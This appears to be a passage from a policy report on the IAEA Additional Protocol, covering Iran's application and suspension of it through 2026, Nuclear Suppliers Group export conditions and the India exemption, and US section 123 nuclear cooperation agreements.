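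President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran started to exceed the deal's limits on enrichment in 2019 but went on applying the Protocol. In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist widely believed to have led Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to stop applying the Protocol unless the other parties restored Iran's banking and oil trade within about two months. They did not, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol on 23 February 2021.

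Iran broke a promise in the deal when it stopped applying the Protocol, though it pointed to passages in the deal saying it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. It did not breach a ratified treaty, because the Protocol had never entered into force. A lawyer could still object to how Iran stopped, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state normally ends provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join, and Iran has never given that notice.

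The IAEA does not rely on this objection. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June, describes Iran's failure to apply the Protocol as contrary to resolutions of the Security Council and the Board, and does not call it a breach of the Protocol itself. The Security Council resolutions date from 2006 to 2010. The 2015 deal had set them aside, so they were not in effect when Iran stopped applying the Protocol in 2021. They came back into effect only in September 2025. They "call upon" Iran to apply and ratify the Protocol, which is weaker wording than their order to suspend enrichment.

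### The dispute over early design information

News reports often mention the Protocol together with "modified Code 3.1", which Iran stopped implementing on the same day. This rule is part of the detailed arrangements under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement and governs when a state must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant. The original version normally required design information at least 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. The modified version requires it as soon as the government decides to build the plant or authorises construction.

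Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003, announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one, and accepted the modified rule again under the 2015 deal. The agency has never agreed that Iran can return to the old rule, because the two sides made the arrangement jointly and neither can change it alone. In its June 2026 report, the agency says that the modified rule is a legal obligation and that Iran's conduct is contrary to the safeguards agreement. It also says Iran is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not implement the modified rule.

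The rule matters for a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared shortly before Israel attacked in June 2025. The agency canceled its first visit when the bombing began, and a year later it still did not know exactly where the plant was. Under the modified rule, Iran would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it, and inspectors might have examined the design long before the war. This dispute would remain even if Iran applied the Protocol in full.

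### What the wider access found

By 2018 the IAEA regularly stated in its quarterly reports on Iran that inspectors had been to every site and location they needed to visit under the Protocol. It gave no numbers and did not list the places, since it treats most such details as confidential. Most of what outsiders know about these visits therefore comes from the few that led to a dispute.

The first of these disputes began in January 2018, when Israeli agents stole a large archive on Iran's past weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. That September Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, named another warehouse, at Turquzabad on the edge of the city, and said Iran had kept nuclear equipment and material there. Inspectors used the Protocol to take swipe samples at Turquzabad in February 2019. The samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, although Iran had never declared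 any nuclear material at the site.

In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two more places, later identified as Varamin and Marivan, where it suspected undeclared work before 2004. Iran refused for months, even though the Protocol requires access at 24 hours' notice. In June the Board called on Iran to comply, and in August and September inspectors took samples, which showed uranium particles at both places. If Iran had refused for another six months, the agency would have lost the legal basis for its requests.

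Iran denied having undeclared material and suggested that saboteurs might have caused the contamination. In 2023 the IAEA accepted that an old mine could explain the particles at Marivan, but it still believed that Iran had carried out explosive tests there. In May 2025 it assessed that Varamin, Marivan and a site in Tehran had been part of a structured programme of undeclared nuclear work that lasted until the early 2000s.

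On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, citing its failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The finding concerned the ordinary safeguards agreement, but much of the physical evidence came from swipes that inspectors could take only because Iran was applying the Protocol at the time. Some of the inspectors' leads came from Israel's archive, so the Protocol alone would probably not have taken them to Turquzabad.

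### What the IAEA lost after February 2021

Since February 2021 Iran has sent no updated declarations under the Protocol, and inspectors have made no complementary access visits in the country. The IAEA therefore cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear work, as it noted in its June 2026 report.

Inspectors also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, so the agency cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has. Iran's retreat from the Protocol only partly explains the monitoring gaps, although FDD (2026), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, attributes them to it. Under the 2015 deal, Iran had accepted cameras, seals and regular checks at these workshops, which went well beyond the Protocol. The Protocol alone would have brought only yearly declarations of output and occasional visits.

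To limit the damage, Grossi agreed with Iran on 21 February 2021 that some cameras would keep recording. Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions. The recordings would have let the agency reconstruct what it had missed. But the sanctions stayed, the agency never received the recordings, and in June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras after the Board passed another resolution criticising it. The agency has since said that it lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning an unbroken record of what Iran had made and where it went. Inspectors could not fully restore that record even if Iran readmitted them, because they would have to rely on Iran's account of the missing years.

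The Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* warns that if Iran has both enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges that the agency cannot account for, it may have what it needs to make weapons-grade material at a hidden site. The association therefore argued in spring 2026 that the Protocol should be a top American priority in any deal.

### From the bombing to a near-total refusal

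Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have not verified that material since.

On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. This went much further than ending the Protocol, because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement is a binding treaty, and the IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Iran did not fully carry out the law. On 9 September Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. By November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to almost all the undamaged facilities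 in Tehran but had not visited any of the bombed ones.

The dispute over sanctions then disrupted this arrangement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Confirms Deal for Access to Iranian Facilities* reports that Britain, France and Germany had threatened to restore the old UN sanctions unless Iran admitted inspectors to the bombed sites, accounted for its enriched uranium and negotiated with Washington. The sanctions returned on 28 September, although Iran, Russia and China say the restoration was invalid. On 20 November the Board demanded precise information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

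The Protocol returned to the negotiations in February 2026. Iran Daily's *Additional Protocol adoption tied to sanctions relief in potential US deal* reports that Tehran could accept it under certain unspecified conditions. Grossi attended indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

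Inspectors stopped work again, returning only to visit the Bushehr power plant on 1–3 June. A week later the Board adopted a resolution telling Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Argentina co-sponsored the resolution, although it has no Protocol of its own.

An American-Iranian memorandum that June briefly offered a way out. In the text i24NEWS published as *Full text of US-Iran MoU read aloud by senior administration official*, the main nuclear paragraph made diluting Iran's enriched uranium under IAEA supervision the baseline method for dealing with the stock, but did not mention the Protocol. The United States also promised to end all sanctions, including the UN and Board resolutions, on a schedule to be agreed. Those resolutions contain the existing demands for the Protocol, so a final deal would have needed a new commitment to replace them.

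The two sides disagreed within days about what they had signed. Grossi said the memorandum gave inspectors access, according to Reuters (2026), while Tehran indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal and the end of sanctions. NDTV's *Hormuz To Truce Talks* attributes the truce's collapse to a dispute over who controlled the Strait of Hormuz, not to inspections. The 60 days for negotiation ran out in August.

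After that deadline passed, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until there was a "protocol" for such visits. He meant a procedure for entering bombed buildings, not the Additional Protocol, as Shafaq News' *Tehran conditions IAEA inspections on new protocol* (2026) makes clear.

On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any new measures in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, called the step "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Board had little left to threaten Iran with, because the old sanctions had returned a year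 earlier.

The positions hardened further in November. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). At the Board, Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections required an end to the attacks and credible guarantees against more, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The next day, the United States, Britain, France and Germany again criticised Iran for not applying and ratifying the Protocol. In 2021 Iran had wanted sanctions relief in return for the Protocol. Now, before it will fully apply even ordinary safeguards, it wants a guarantee against attack, which is much harder for the United States to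 give convincingly, especially on Israel's behalf.

Iran might also leave the NPT. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider it. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026) notes that the idea had previously circulated mainly in parliament, which received a withdrawal bill in March. Iran was still a party that month, and it officially maintains that it does not want nuclear weapons. Leaving would also end its comprehensive safeguards agreement and any duty to admit inspectors.

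### Iran's complaint that cooperation did not protect it

On 10 June 2026, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board that Iran had accepted the most extensive verification in the agency's history for nearly 25 years, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of even one gram of nuclear material (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*). Iran's safeguarded facilities were bombed anyway, the day after the Board found Iran non-compliant. Najafi also said that the agency had dismissed Iran's warnings of an attack as "perceived threats".

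Some of this is hard to dispute, since Natanz and Fordow were declared plants that inspectors visited regularly. Najafi added that, according to the IAEA's report for 2024, Iran accounted for more than 72 percent of verification work in states with a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol. Most states in that group have almost nothing to inspect, which makes the percentage less impressive, but Iran clearly hosted a great many inspections.

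His argument about diversion is weaker because it leaves out the undeclared material that the agency had been asking about since 2019. Since the attacks, the agency has also said that it cannot conclude that no diversion took place. Iran was not cooperating as fully as it could have in June 2025. It had stopped applying the Protocol four years earlier and was the only state without nuclear weapons to have made uranium enriched to 60 percent. The attacks do not show what would have happened if Iran had still been applying the Protocol and keeping to the limits of the 2015 deal.

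A more specific fear is that inspections help the attacker. Gharibabadi suggested that the agency's request for access was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. Inspectors would have to report on the condition of the plants and the uranium, and any government on the Board could use those reports to learn what was left to bomb. The Protocol would add to this fear, because Iran would have to declare its centrifuge workshops and the use of every building on its nuclear sites. In June 2025 Israel struck two centrifuge production sites, at Karaj and in Tehran, that the agency had monitored under the 2015 deal. The strikes don't show that Israel used the agency's information, since it also killed scientists at their homes and evidently had good intelligence of its own.

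The United States and its three European partners answered Najafi at the same meeting. Their statement, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), argues that the visit to Bushehr proved Iran could arrange inspections when it wanted to, and that there was no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. But Bushehr is a working power station and the enrichment plants were bombed, so access to Bushehr is weak evidence that the plants were safe to inspect. The argument also sounds odd from the United States, which did some of the bombing and had attacked again less than four months earlier. The legal part of the reply is much stronger. No clause in Iran's safeguards agreement lets it suspend inspections because another state has attacked it, and Iran could at least send the overdue reports on its uranium without letting anyone into a damaged building.

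Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" (IAEA, 2026), and his reports acknowledge that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that in November he proposed small technical steps towards the return of inspectors instead of full access at once. Iran still accuses him of failing to condemn the attacks. He has little else to offer, since the agency can't protect nuclear sites or punish anyone who bombs them.

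Other holdouts may conclude from this that inspections put them at risk without protecting them, but there is no sign so far that any of the 140 states with the Protocol in force has reconsidered. Syria did the opposite and declared Assad's uranium after Israel had reportedly threatened to bomb the site. But its new government had no programme it wanted to keep, so openness was an easy way to remove the reason for an attack.

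### What the two periods of access were worth

Sceptics of deals like the one in 2015 conclude that access granted in return for sanctions relief lasts only as long as the relief. Both Iranian episodes fit, since Iran stopped applying the Protocol in 2006 when the Board reported it to the Security Council, and in 2021 because American sanctions had returned. The second fits less closely, because Iran kept applying the Protocol for two years and nine months after the United States left the deal, and gave up the limits on enrichment well before it gave up inspections. Its government apparently valued the Protocol as a way to keep Europe on its side, and stopped applying it only when parliament forced it to after an assassination.

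If Iran had ratified the Protocol, stopping would have been a clear breach of a treaty, and the Board would have had firmer grounds to act. Iran might then have kept applying it through the quieter crisis of 2021, when the government was looking for measures it could drop without openly breaking the law. But ratification would probably not have kept inspectors in Iran through two bombing campaigns. Iran stopped implementing modified Code 3.1 even though the agency considers the rule binding, and since 2025 it has shut inspectors out of most of its declared facilities despite a safeguards agreement in force since 1974.

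The case for temporary access is that inspectors learned things they could not have learned otherwise. The swipe samples from Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan still exist, and they support conclusions about Iran's past activities that hold even though Iran now refuses access. But a centrifuge count from early 2021 is of little use, because Iran may have built thousands more since. For monitoring centrifuges, temporary access is therefore useful mainly while it lasts.

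Iranian officials can see the same swipe samples as a reason never to apply the Protocol again. Iran let inspectors into three undeclared sites, the samples led to years of questions, and the Board's finding came the day before Israel attacked. Israel had its own reasons for the war and would very likely have attacked without the finding. But a government with past nuclear work to hide will notice that applying the Protocol helped expose Iran's, and that Iran had no agreed way to admit old work without being punished. South Africa and Libya did better after disclosing their weapons programmes because both had already decided to give them up. Any new agreement that includes the Protocol will have to settle what happens when inspectors find evidence of old violations, or Iran will have good reason to limit where they can go.

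## Should suppliers sell nuclear technology only to states with the Protocol?

Iran applied the Protocol in return for sanctions relief. Countries that export reactors, uranium and nuclear equipment could also encourage states to adopt it by refusing to supply any state without one. Most of these exporters already require a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The United States and several allies have wanted to require the Protocol as well since 2004, but other suppliers have agreed to this only for enrichment and reprocessing technology, with an alternative for Argentina and Brazil.

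### How the suppliers coordinate

The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 governments that follow common guidelines for nuclear exports. Seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget, and members take turns as chair. Argentina chaired the group in 2025–26, so the IAEA published the group's latest account of how it works as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

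By that account, the guidelines are not legally binding. Members adopt them by consensus and put them into effect through their own export laws. A company that wants to sell a reactor applies to its own government for a licence, and the group as a whole does not decide on the application. Other members can complain about a sale but cannot stop it. In 2001, for example, Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur power station under an exception for safety, although nearly all the other members thought the exception did not apply.

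The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, which gives every member a veto. Three members (Argentina, Belarus and Brazil) have no Protocol in force, so a rule against selling to states without one would need the agreement of three governments that it would penalise.

### One rule for reactors, another for enrichment

The guidelines cover nuclear material and a "trigger list" of items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use. Under paragraph 4 of the 2016 version, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), suppliers should transfer these items to a state without nuclear weapons only if it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The group adopted this condition in 1992 and still gave it as the condition of supply in slides it presented during the NPT Review Conference in May (Nuclear Suppliers Group,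 2026).

Paragraph 4 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines doesn't mention the Protocol, though it lets each member add its own conditions. Russia therefore kept to the guidelines when it sold the El Dabaa reactors to Egypt, which has no Protocol in force.

Paragraph 6, the only one that mentions the Protocol, sets stricter terms for enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material for weapons. The recipient must belong to the NPT and fully comply with it, must not be in serious breach of its safeguards agreement, and must promise the supplier that safeguards on the plant will be permanent. A supplier should authorise the sale only if the recipient has a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force "or, pending this, is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". These may include "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear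 materials" that the IAEA's Board has approved. That phrase fits ABACC, and it resolved Argentina and Brazil's objection to a rule that would have excluded them.

Under paragraph 7, suppliers of an established enrichment technology should avoid, as far as practicable, teaching even a qualified buyer how to design and manufacture equipment such as centrifuges. They should also seek terms that prevent the buyer from copying the plant, and a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20 percent.

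### From Bush's proposal to the 2011 guideline

President George W. Bush proposed a much broader rule on 11 February 2004, days after A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, Bush (2004) said that from the following year only states that had signed the Protocol should be able to import equipment for their civilian nuclear programmes. He also wanted suppliers to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have full-scale, working plants, even if it had signed the Protocol.

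The proposal required only a signature, which was a weakness because signing gives inspectors no new access. The Arms Control Association described it at the time as covering governments not "bound" by a Protocol, which would have been tougher. That version would also have been awkward for the United States, which signed its Protocol in 1998 but did not bring it into force until 2009. At the end of 2004, about two-thirds of the states without nuclear weapons had no Protocol in force, so a strict 2005 deadline would have cut most of them off, though few were planning to buy a reactor.

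The leaders of the G8, which then included Russia, agreed in June 2004 to make the Protocol a condition of nuclear supply and aimed to change the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines by the end of 2005. According to an NTI analysis that year, the idea had support from both parties in the US Congress, but the administration would have great difficulty putting it into effect. This prediction proved correct, as Argentina and Brazil would not accept a general condition, and the group spent the next few years on the narrower question of enrichment and reprocessing.

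Bush's outright ban failed there too, partly because Canada, a major uranium producer, wanted to keep the option of enriching its own. By November 2008 members had drafted criteria instead. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2011), the draft required the Protocol or, to satisfy Argentina and Brazil, a regional arrangement that "operates to achieve the same objective". Only ABACC and Euratom could fit that description. South Africa also objected to the condition, despite having a Protocol, and insisted on changes to the draft.

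Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, argued that exempting Argentina and Brazil would undermine the wider effort to establish the Protocol. His concern was reasonable, because no other holdout could use the exemption given to these two prominent ones. But either country could have blocked a rule without the exemption, leaving the group's members with no common rule on the Protocol.

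The group reached agreement at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in June 2011. The negotiations had taken more than six years, according to the Brazilian government's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2011). The United States had asked for much more, but it welcomed the result in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011).

The final version of the clause gives ABACC less credit than the 2008 draft did. It no longer describes a regional arrangement as achieving the same objective as the Protocol, and the words "pending this" imply that the Protocol should follow. But it sets no deadline, and fifteen years later neither country has signed the Protocol. The word "including" also allows for safeguards agreements that are not regional. According to an article for the Arms Control Association, the clause reflects an agreement that the greater risk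 from these technologies warranted more safeguards. That was surely the intention, but a supplier eager to make a sale could interpret the clause more loosely.

The rule has rarely mattered, because very few countries sell enrichment or reprocessing plants and hardly any state without a Protocol is trying to buy one. Argentina and Brazil developed their own enrichment technology. Saudi Arabia, which wants to enrich uranium, may be the first serious test.

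### The exemption for India

In September 2008, while it was still arguing over the Protocol, the group exempted India from the 1992 condition. Members may now sell India reactors, fuel and equipment for civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, although it has nuclear weapons, has never joined the NPT and keeps part of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors. The group noted several Indian commitments, which included separating civilian plants from military ones, adhering to an Additional Protocol, following the group's guidelines and continuing a moratorium on nuclear tests. Of the 22 power reactors India then had or was building, it listed 14 as civilian, six of which were already subject to safeguards.

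India agreed to this separation in its earlier bargain with the United States, and the IAEA inspects the civilian plants under a safeguards agreement separate from India's Protocol. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on air power and strategy, wrongly presents the separation as part of the Protocol. The Protocol, which India signed in May 2009 and brought into force in July 2014, mainly obliges India to report its nuclear exports to the IAEA, and it makes visas and communications easier for inspectors. It omits the declarations on mines, research and centrifuge workshops that the model text requires, and gives inspectors no complementary access.

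Holdouts can argue that the suppliers' conditions depend on who the buyer is. Brazil has put all its nuclear material under safeguards, yet it would have lost the right to import reactor equipment under Bush's 2004 proposal. In 2008, his administration persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to allow sales to India, which kept its weapons. The exemption also contradicts the NPT parties' 1995 agreement that new supply to a state without recognised nuclear-weapon status should require comprehensive safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire such weapons.

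Egypt has the strongest case for complaint. It renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group when India got its exemption. At the treaty's 2026 Review Conference, it complained that states outside the treaty escape the restrictions on members. Argentina, Belarus and Brazil have a weaker case because they belonged to the group in 2008 and any of them could have vetoed the exemption.

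Defenders of the exemption say India would never have disarmed to buy reactors, so the choice was between more inspection and none. The bargain put eight more reactors under safeguards and brought India's export controls closer to the group's. They can also argue that full complementary access would make little sense in India, because the IAEA has no reason to search for undeclared nuclear work in a country that openly has a military programme. Critics answer that imported uranium for civilian reactors leaves more of India's own for weapons, and India was short of uranium in 2008.

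The exemption's defenders make a reasonable case that it was worth having, but it still treated states unequally. India can buy a reactor while keeping eight of its own outside safeguards, whereas a state that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons must put all its nuclear material under safeguards to buy the same one.

The 2011 guideline took back a little of what India had gained. It limits enrichment and reprocessing technology to parties to the NPT, which excludes India despite its Protocol. The Hindu (2011) reported that the guideline would "effectively nullify" India's exemption in that field.

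### What individual suppliers require

Since the group does not require the Protocol for ordinary exports, each supplier decides for itself.

| Supplier | Requires the Protocol? | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes, for uranium | Announced the condition in 2005 and now applies it to all buyers |
| Japan | Yes, in its nuclear cooperation agreements | Accepted India's narrow Protocol in an agreement that took effect in 2017 |
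| Canada | Apparently not | Did not include it in a 2018 list of its main requirements; still lists a 1996 agreement with Argentina |
| Russia | No | Agreed in 2015 to build four reactors in Egypt; started up reactors it built in Belarus in 2020 and 2023 |
| China | No | Signed a contract in 2022 for a reactor in Argentina, not yet built; completed four reactors in Pakistan between 2016 and 2022 |

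Australia has the clearest rule. The Australian Safeguards and Non-proliferation Office's *Australia's Uranium Export policy* makes the Protocol a "pre-condition" for supplying uranium to any state, including those with nuclear weapons. The foreign ministry's *Australia's Uranium Export Policies* adds that the Protocol must be in force, and reports 25 cooperation agreements covering 43 countries and Taiwan.

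Australia loses few uranium sales under this policy, because only a handful of power reactors are in countries without the Protocol and most of those have another source of fuel. Belarus and Iran buy fuel from Russia, and Brazil mines its own uranium. The policy also doesn't restrict what Australia buys. Australia's only operating research reactor came from Argentina, which doesn't have the Protocol.

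In October 2012, Australia exempted India from its rule that customers must be parties to the NPT. It did not need to waive its Protocol condition, because India's version satisfied it. The two countries cleared the last obstacle to uranium exports in 2026, according to The Tribune's *Why did Australia wait over a decade to supply uranium to India*. A supplier with one of the strictest rules in the world therefore accepted a Protocol that gives inspectors no new access to any building. If a condition requires only "an Additional Protocol", a buyer with enough influence can meet it with a very weak one.

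Japan's nuclear agreements require the partner to conclude a Protocol, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's annual report on nuclear policy (2026). Canada's position is less clear. Canada's *Implementation of the action plan agreed at the 2010 Review Conference* (2018) describes a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Protocol together as the verification standard under the NPT, but its list of what Canada requires of nuclear partners, such as peaceful use and Canadian consent to reprocessing, does not mention the Protocol.

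The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *International agreements* still lists Canada's agreement with Argentina, but that agreement predates the model Protocol, so it does not show what Canada would demand of a new partner. Hiroshima for Peace notes that Canada has also exported uranium to India.

In principle, Canada wants a stricter rule. It is one of eleven countries behind the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a joint paper on verification, exports and other NPT questions. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, both this group and the NPDI want the Protocol to be a condition of new supply to states without nuclear weapons. A government can reasonably support a common rule without applying it alone, since acting alone would lose it sales to competitors without changing the buyer's policy.

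Russia and China have sold nuclear technology to states without the Protocol. China has even supplied reactors to Pakistan without requiring comprehensive safeguards. It argues that a deal made before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 covers the later reactors, but the United States and others have disputed this.

### The case for a common condition

A supplier has most influence before it signs a contract. A government choosing its first nuclear power station wants fuel, training and loans as well as a reactor, and may accept inspections to get them. Once construction starts, the supplier also has a lot to lose. Russia could threaten to stop work at El Dabaa if Egypt refused the Protocol, but it has lent Egypt most of the money for the plant, and stopping would put that loan at risk.

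The period before a sale is also a good time to improve inspection, because the buyer is about to train engineers, set up a regulator and write new nuclear laws. Including the Protocol's requirements in those laws from the start is easier than adding them later.

These advantages shrink if other suppliers do not set the same condition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's slides describe common rules as a way of "creating a level playing field", so that no exporter wins business by asking for weaker safeguards. An older comparison by Pillsbury, an American law firm that advises the nuclear industry, found that American exporters already faced "unique and substantial hurdles" because their government's rules went beyond the group's guidelines. The firm's clients would benefit from looser rules, but a buyer that dislikes a strict supplier's terms can still go elsewhere, and the supplier then loses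 both the contract and the chance to improve inspection.

Exempting one country can also weaken demands on others. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, warns in *Are US-Saudi Nuclear Talks Eroding Safeguards Standards?* that not requiring Saudi Arabia to adopt the Protocol could reduce incentives for stronger verification elsewhere. His argument applies to any well-known buyer, because the next buyer will ask for the same terms.

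### Does Article IV forbid it?

Many developing countries object that requiring the Protocol as a condition of supply would violate the NPT. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. For exports, Article III already requires safeguards on nuclear material. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, the Non-Aligned Movement argues that suppliers should place no restrictions on a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the movement calls the "universal standard for verification".

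The treaty doesn't fully support this argument, because Article IV gives states a right to use nuclear energy but not a right to buy a reactor from a particular country. Nor does it oblige Australia to sell anyone uranium. In its description of itself, issued as an IAEA document, the group treats export licensing as a sovereign decision, as it is for other goods. Holdouts also call joining the Protocol a sovereign decision, so they cannot easily deny suppliers a similar freedom.

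Egypt cannot build a large power reactor by itself. If every country that sells them required the Protocol, Egypt could refuse it only by giving up nuclear power. The requirement would work because Egypt had no alternative, but for the same reason Egypt could fairly say it was being compelled to accept a supposedly voluntary agreement.

Suppliers could still defend such a rule, because the NPT also obliges them not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and the Protocol would help the IAEA find out whether a customer was trying to get them. But the exception they made for India would make the rule harder to defend.

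### What past conditions achieved

Egypt offers the best comparison. The difficulty of buying reactors helped persuade it to ratify the NPT in 1981, but did not persuade it to accept the Protocol before its 2015 deal with Russia. Egypt had few alternatives in 1981, whereas by 2015 Russia was willing to supply reactors without asking for the Protocol and to lend most of the money. Egypt's resentment of Israel's exemption had also grown.

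Belarus would also have been a good candidate. It had already signed the Protocol and relied on Russia for its reactors, fuel and financing, so Russia could probably have persuaded Belarus to ratify it without giving up much.

The Emirates accepted both the Protocol and strict supply terms, but Australia cannot claim much credit for the Emirates joining the Protocol. The National's *Australia finalises uranium export deal with UAE* describes strict conditions on the use and security of Australian uranium. That agreement took effect in 2014, more than three years after the Emirates' Protocol entered into force. There is also no obvious case of another country joining the Protocol to buy Australian uranium.

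India shows how a large country can outlast a condition on nuclear supply. The 1992 rule kept most foreign reactors and fuel from it for sixteen years. During that time India tested nuclear weapons again, built its own reactors and ran them below capacity when uranium was scarce. The suppliers then exempted India from the rule. In return they got an Additional Protocol that India would otherwise have had little reason to sign, but they gave up their main leverage before the Protocol was in force and did not insist on the model text.

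A condition on ordinary exports would have even less effect on Brazil, which mines and enriches its own uranium, and Argentina would probably take the same position as Brazil. Losing foreign fuel or parts would hurt both countries, but a threat to cut off these supplies would also confirm Brazil's view that foreigners use nuclear trade to control it.

If the G8 had secured a common rule in 2005, the rule might therefore have brought Belarus and perhaps Egypt into the Protocol, but probably neither Argentina nor Brazil. That would have been useful, since Belarus and Egypt have six of the twelve power reactors now operating or under construction in the four countries. Today the group cannot adopt such a rule without the consent of Argentina, Belarus and Brazil, and Russia has no commercial reason to want it.

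Suppliers could also strengthen safeguards in a way that asks less of the buyer. A separate paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2011) proposed a second safeguards agreement, tied to the supplied equipment, that would take over if the buyer left the NPT. Under the existing guidelines, the buyer only has to promise a new agreement if its comprehensive one ends, and a government that had just left the treaty might not keep that promise. A backup agreement could not replace the Protocol, because it would not help inspectors look for hidden workshops. But a holdout might find it easier to accept, because it covers only what the holdout buys.

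Individual suppliers can still require the Protocol in new agreements, and have good reason to when a country is buying its first reactor and has not yet chosen a seller. They should specify the full model text and require its entry into force before delivery. Otherwise they may get a weaker version, as happened with India's exemption. Suppliers that made the same demand of Argentina or Brazil would probably lose the sale, and inspectors would still be without the Protocol.

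## How have United States agreements treated the Protocol, from the Emirates to Saudi Arabia?

In 2004 the United States pushed for suppliers to make the Protocol a common condition of nuclear supply, but it has not applied that condition consistently in its own agreements. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted the Protocol and also gave up enrichment and reprocessing. In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that requires neither step. The IAEA will instead get some extra access in Saudi Arabia, but only at places where the two countries work together.

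### What section 123 requires

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows the United States to make major nuclear exports, such as reactors and their fuel, only to partners with which it has a cooperation agreement. It has negotiated these "123 agreements" with 50 countries, as well as Taiwan and the IAEA, according to the National Law Review.

The act sets nine conditions, which the Arms Control Association (2026) lists in a guide to the Saudi agreement. The partner must promise to guard American supplies properly, to keep them under safeguards permanently and not to use them for weapons. It needs American consent to pass them on, and to enrich or reprocess material obtained through the agreement. If it explodes a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the supplies back. A partner without nuclear weapons must also have IAEA safeguards on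 all its nuclear material, a condition that a comprehensive safeguards agreement meets.

The nine conditions include neither the Protocol nor a ban on enrichment. The right of consent comes closest to a ban, but it covers only material and equipment connected with the agreement, so a partner would not need American permission to enrich its own uranium in its own centrifuges.

An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect after Congress has had 90 days of continuous session to review it, unless Congress passes a law to stop it. The president can exempt a partner from a condition, but then Congress has to vote to approve the agreement. India's agreement needed such a vote because India keeps part of its nuclear industry outside safeguards. The administration submitted the Saudi agreement as one that meets every condition, so it needs no vote.

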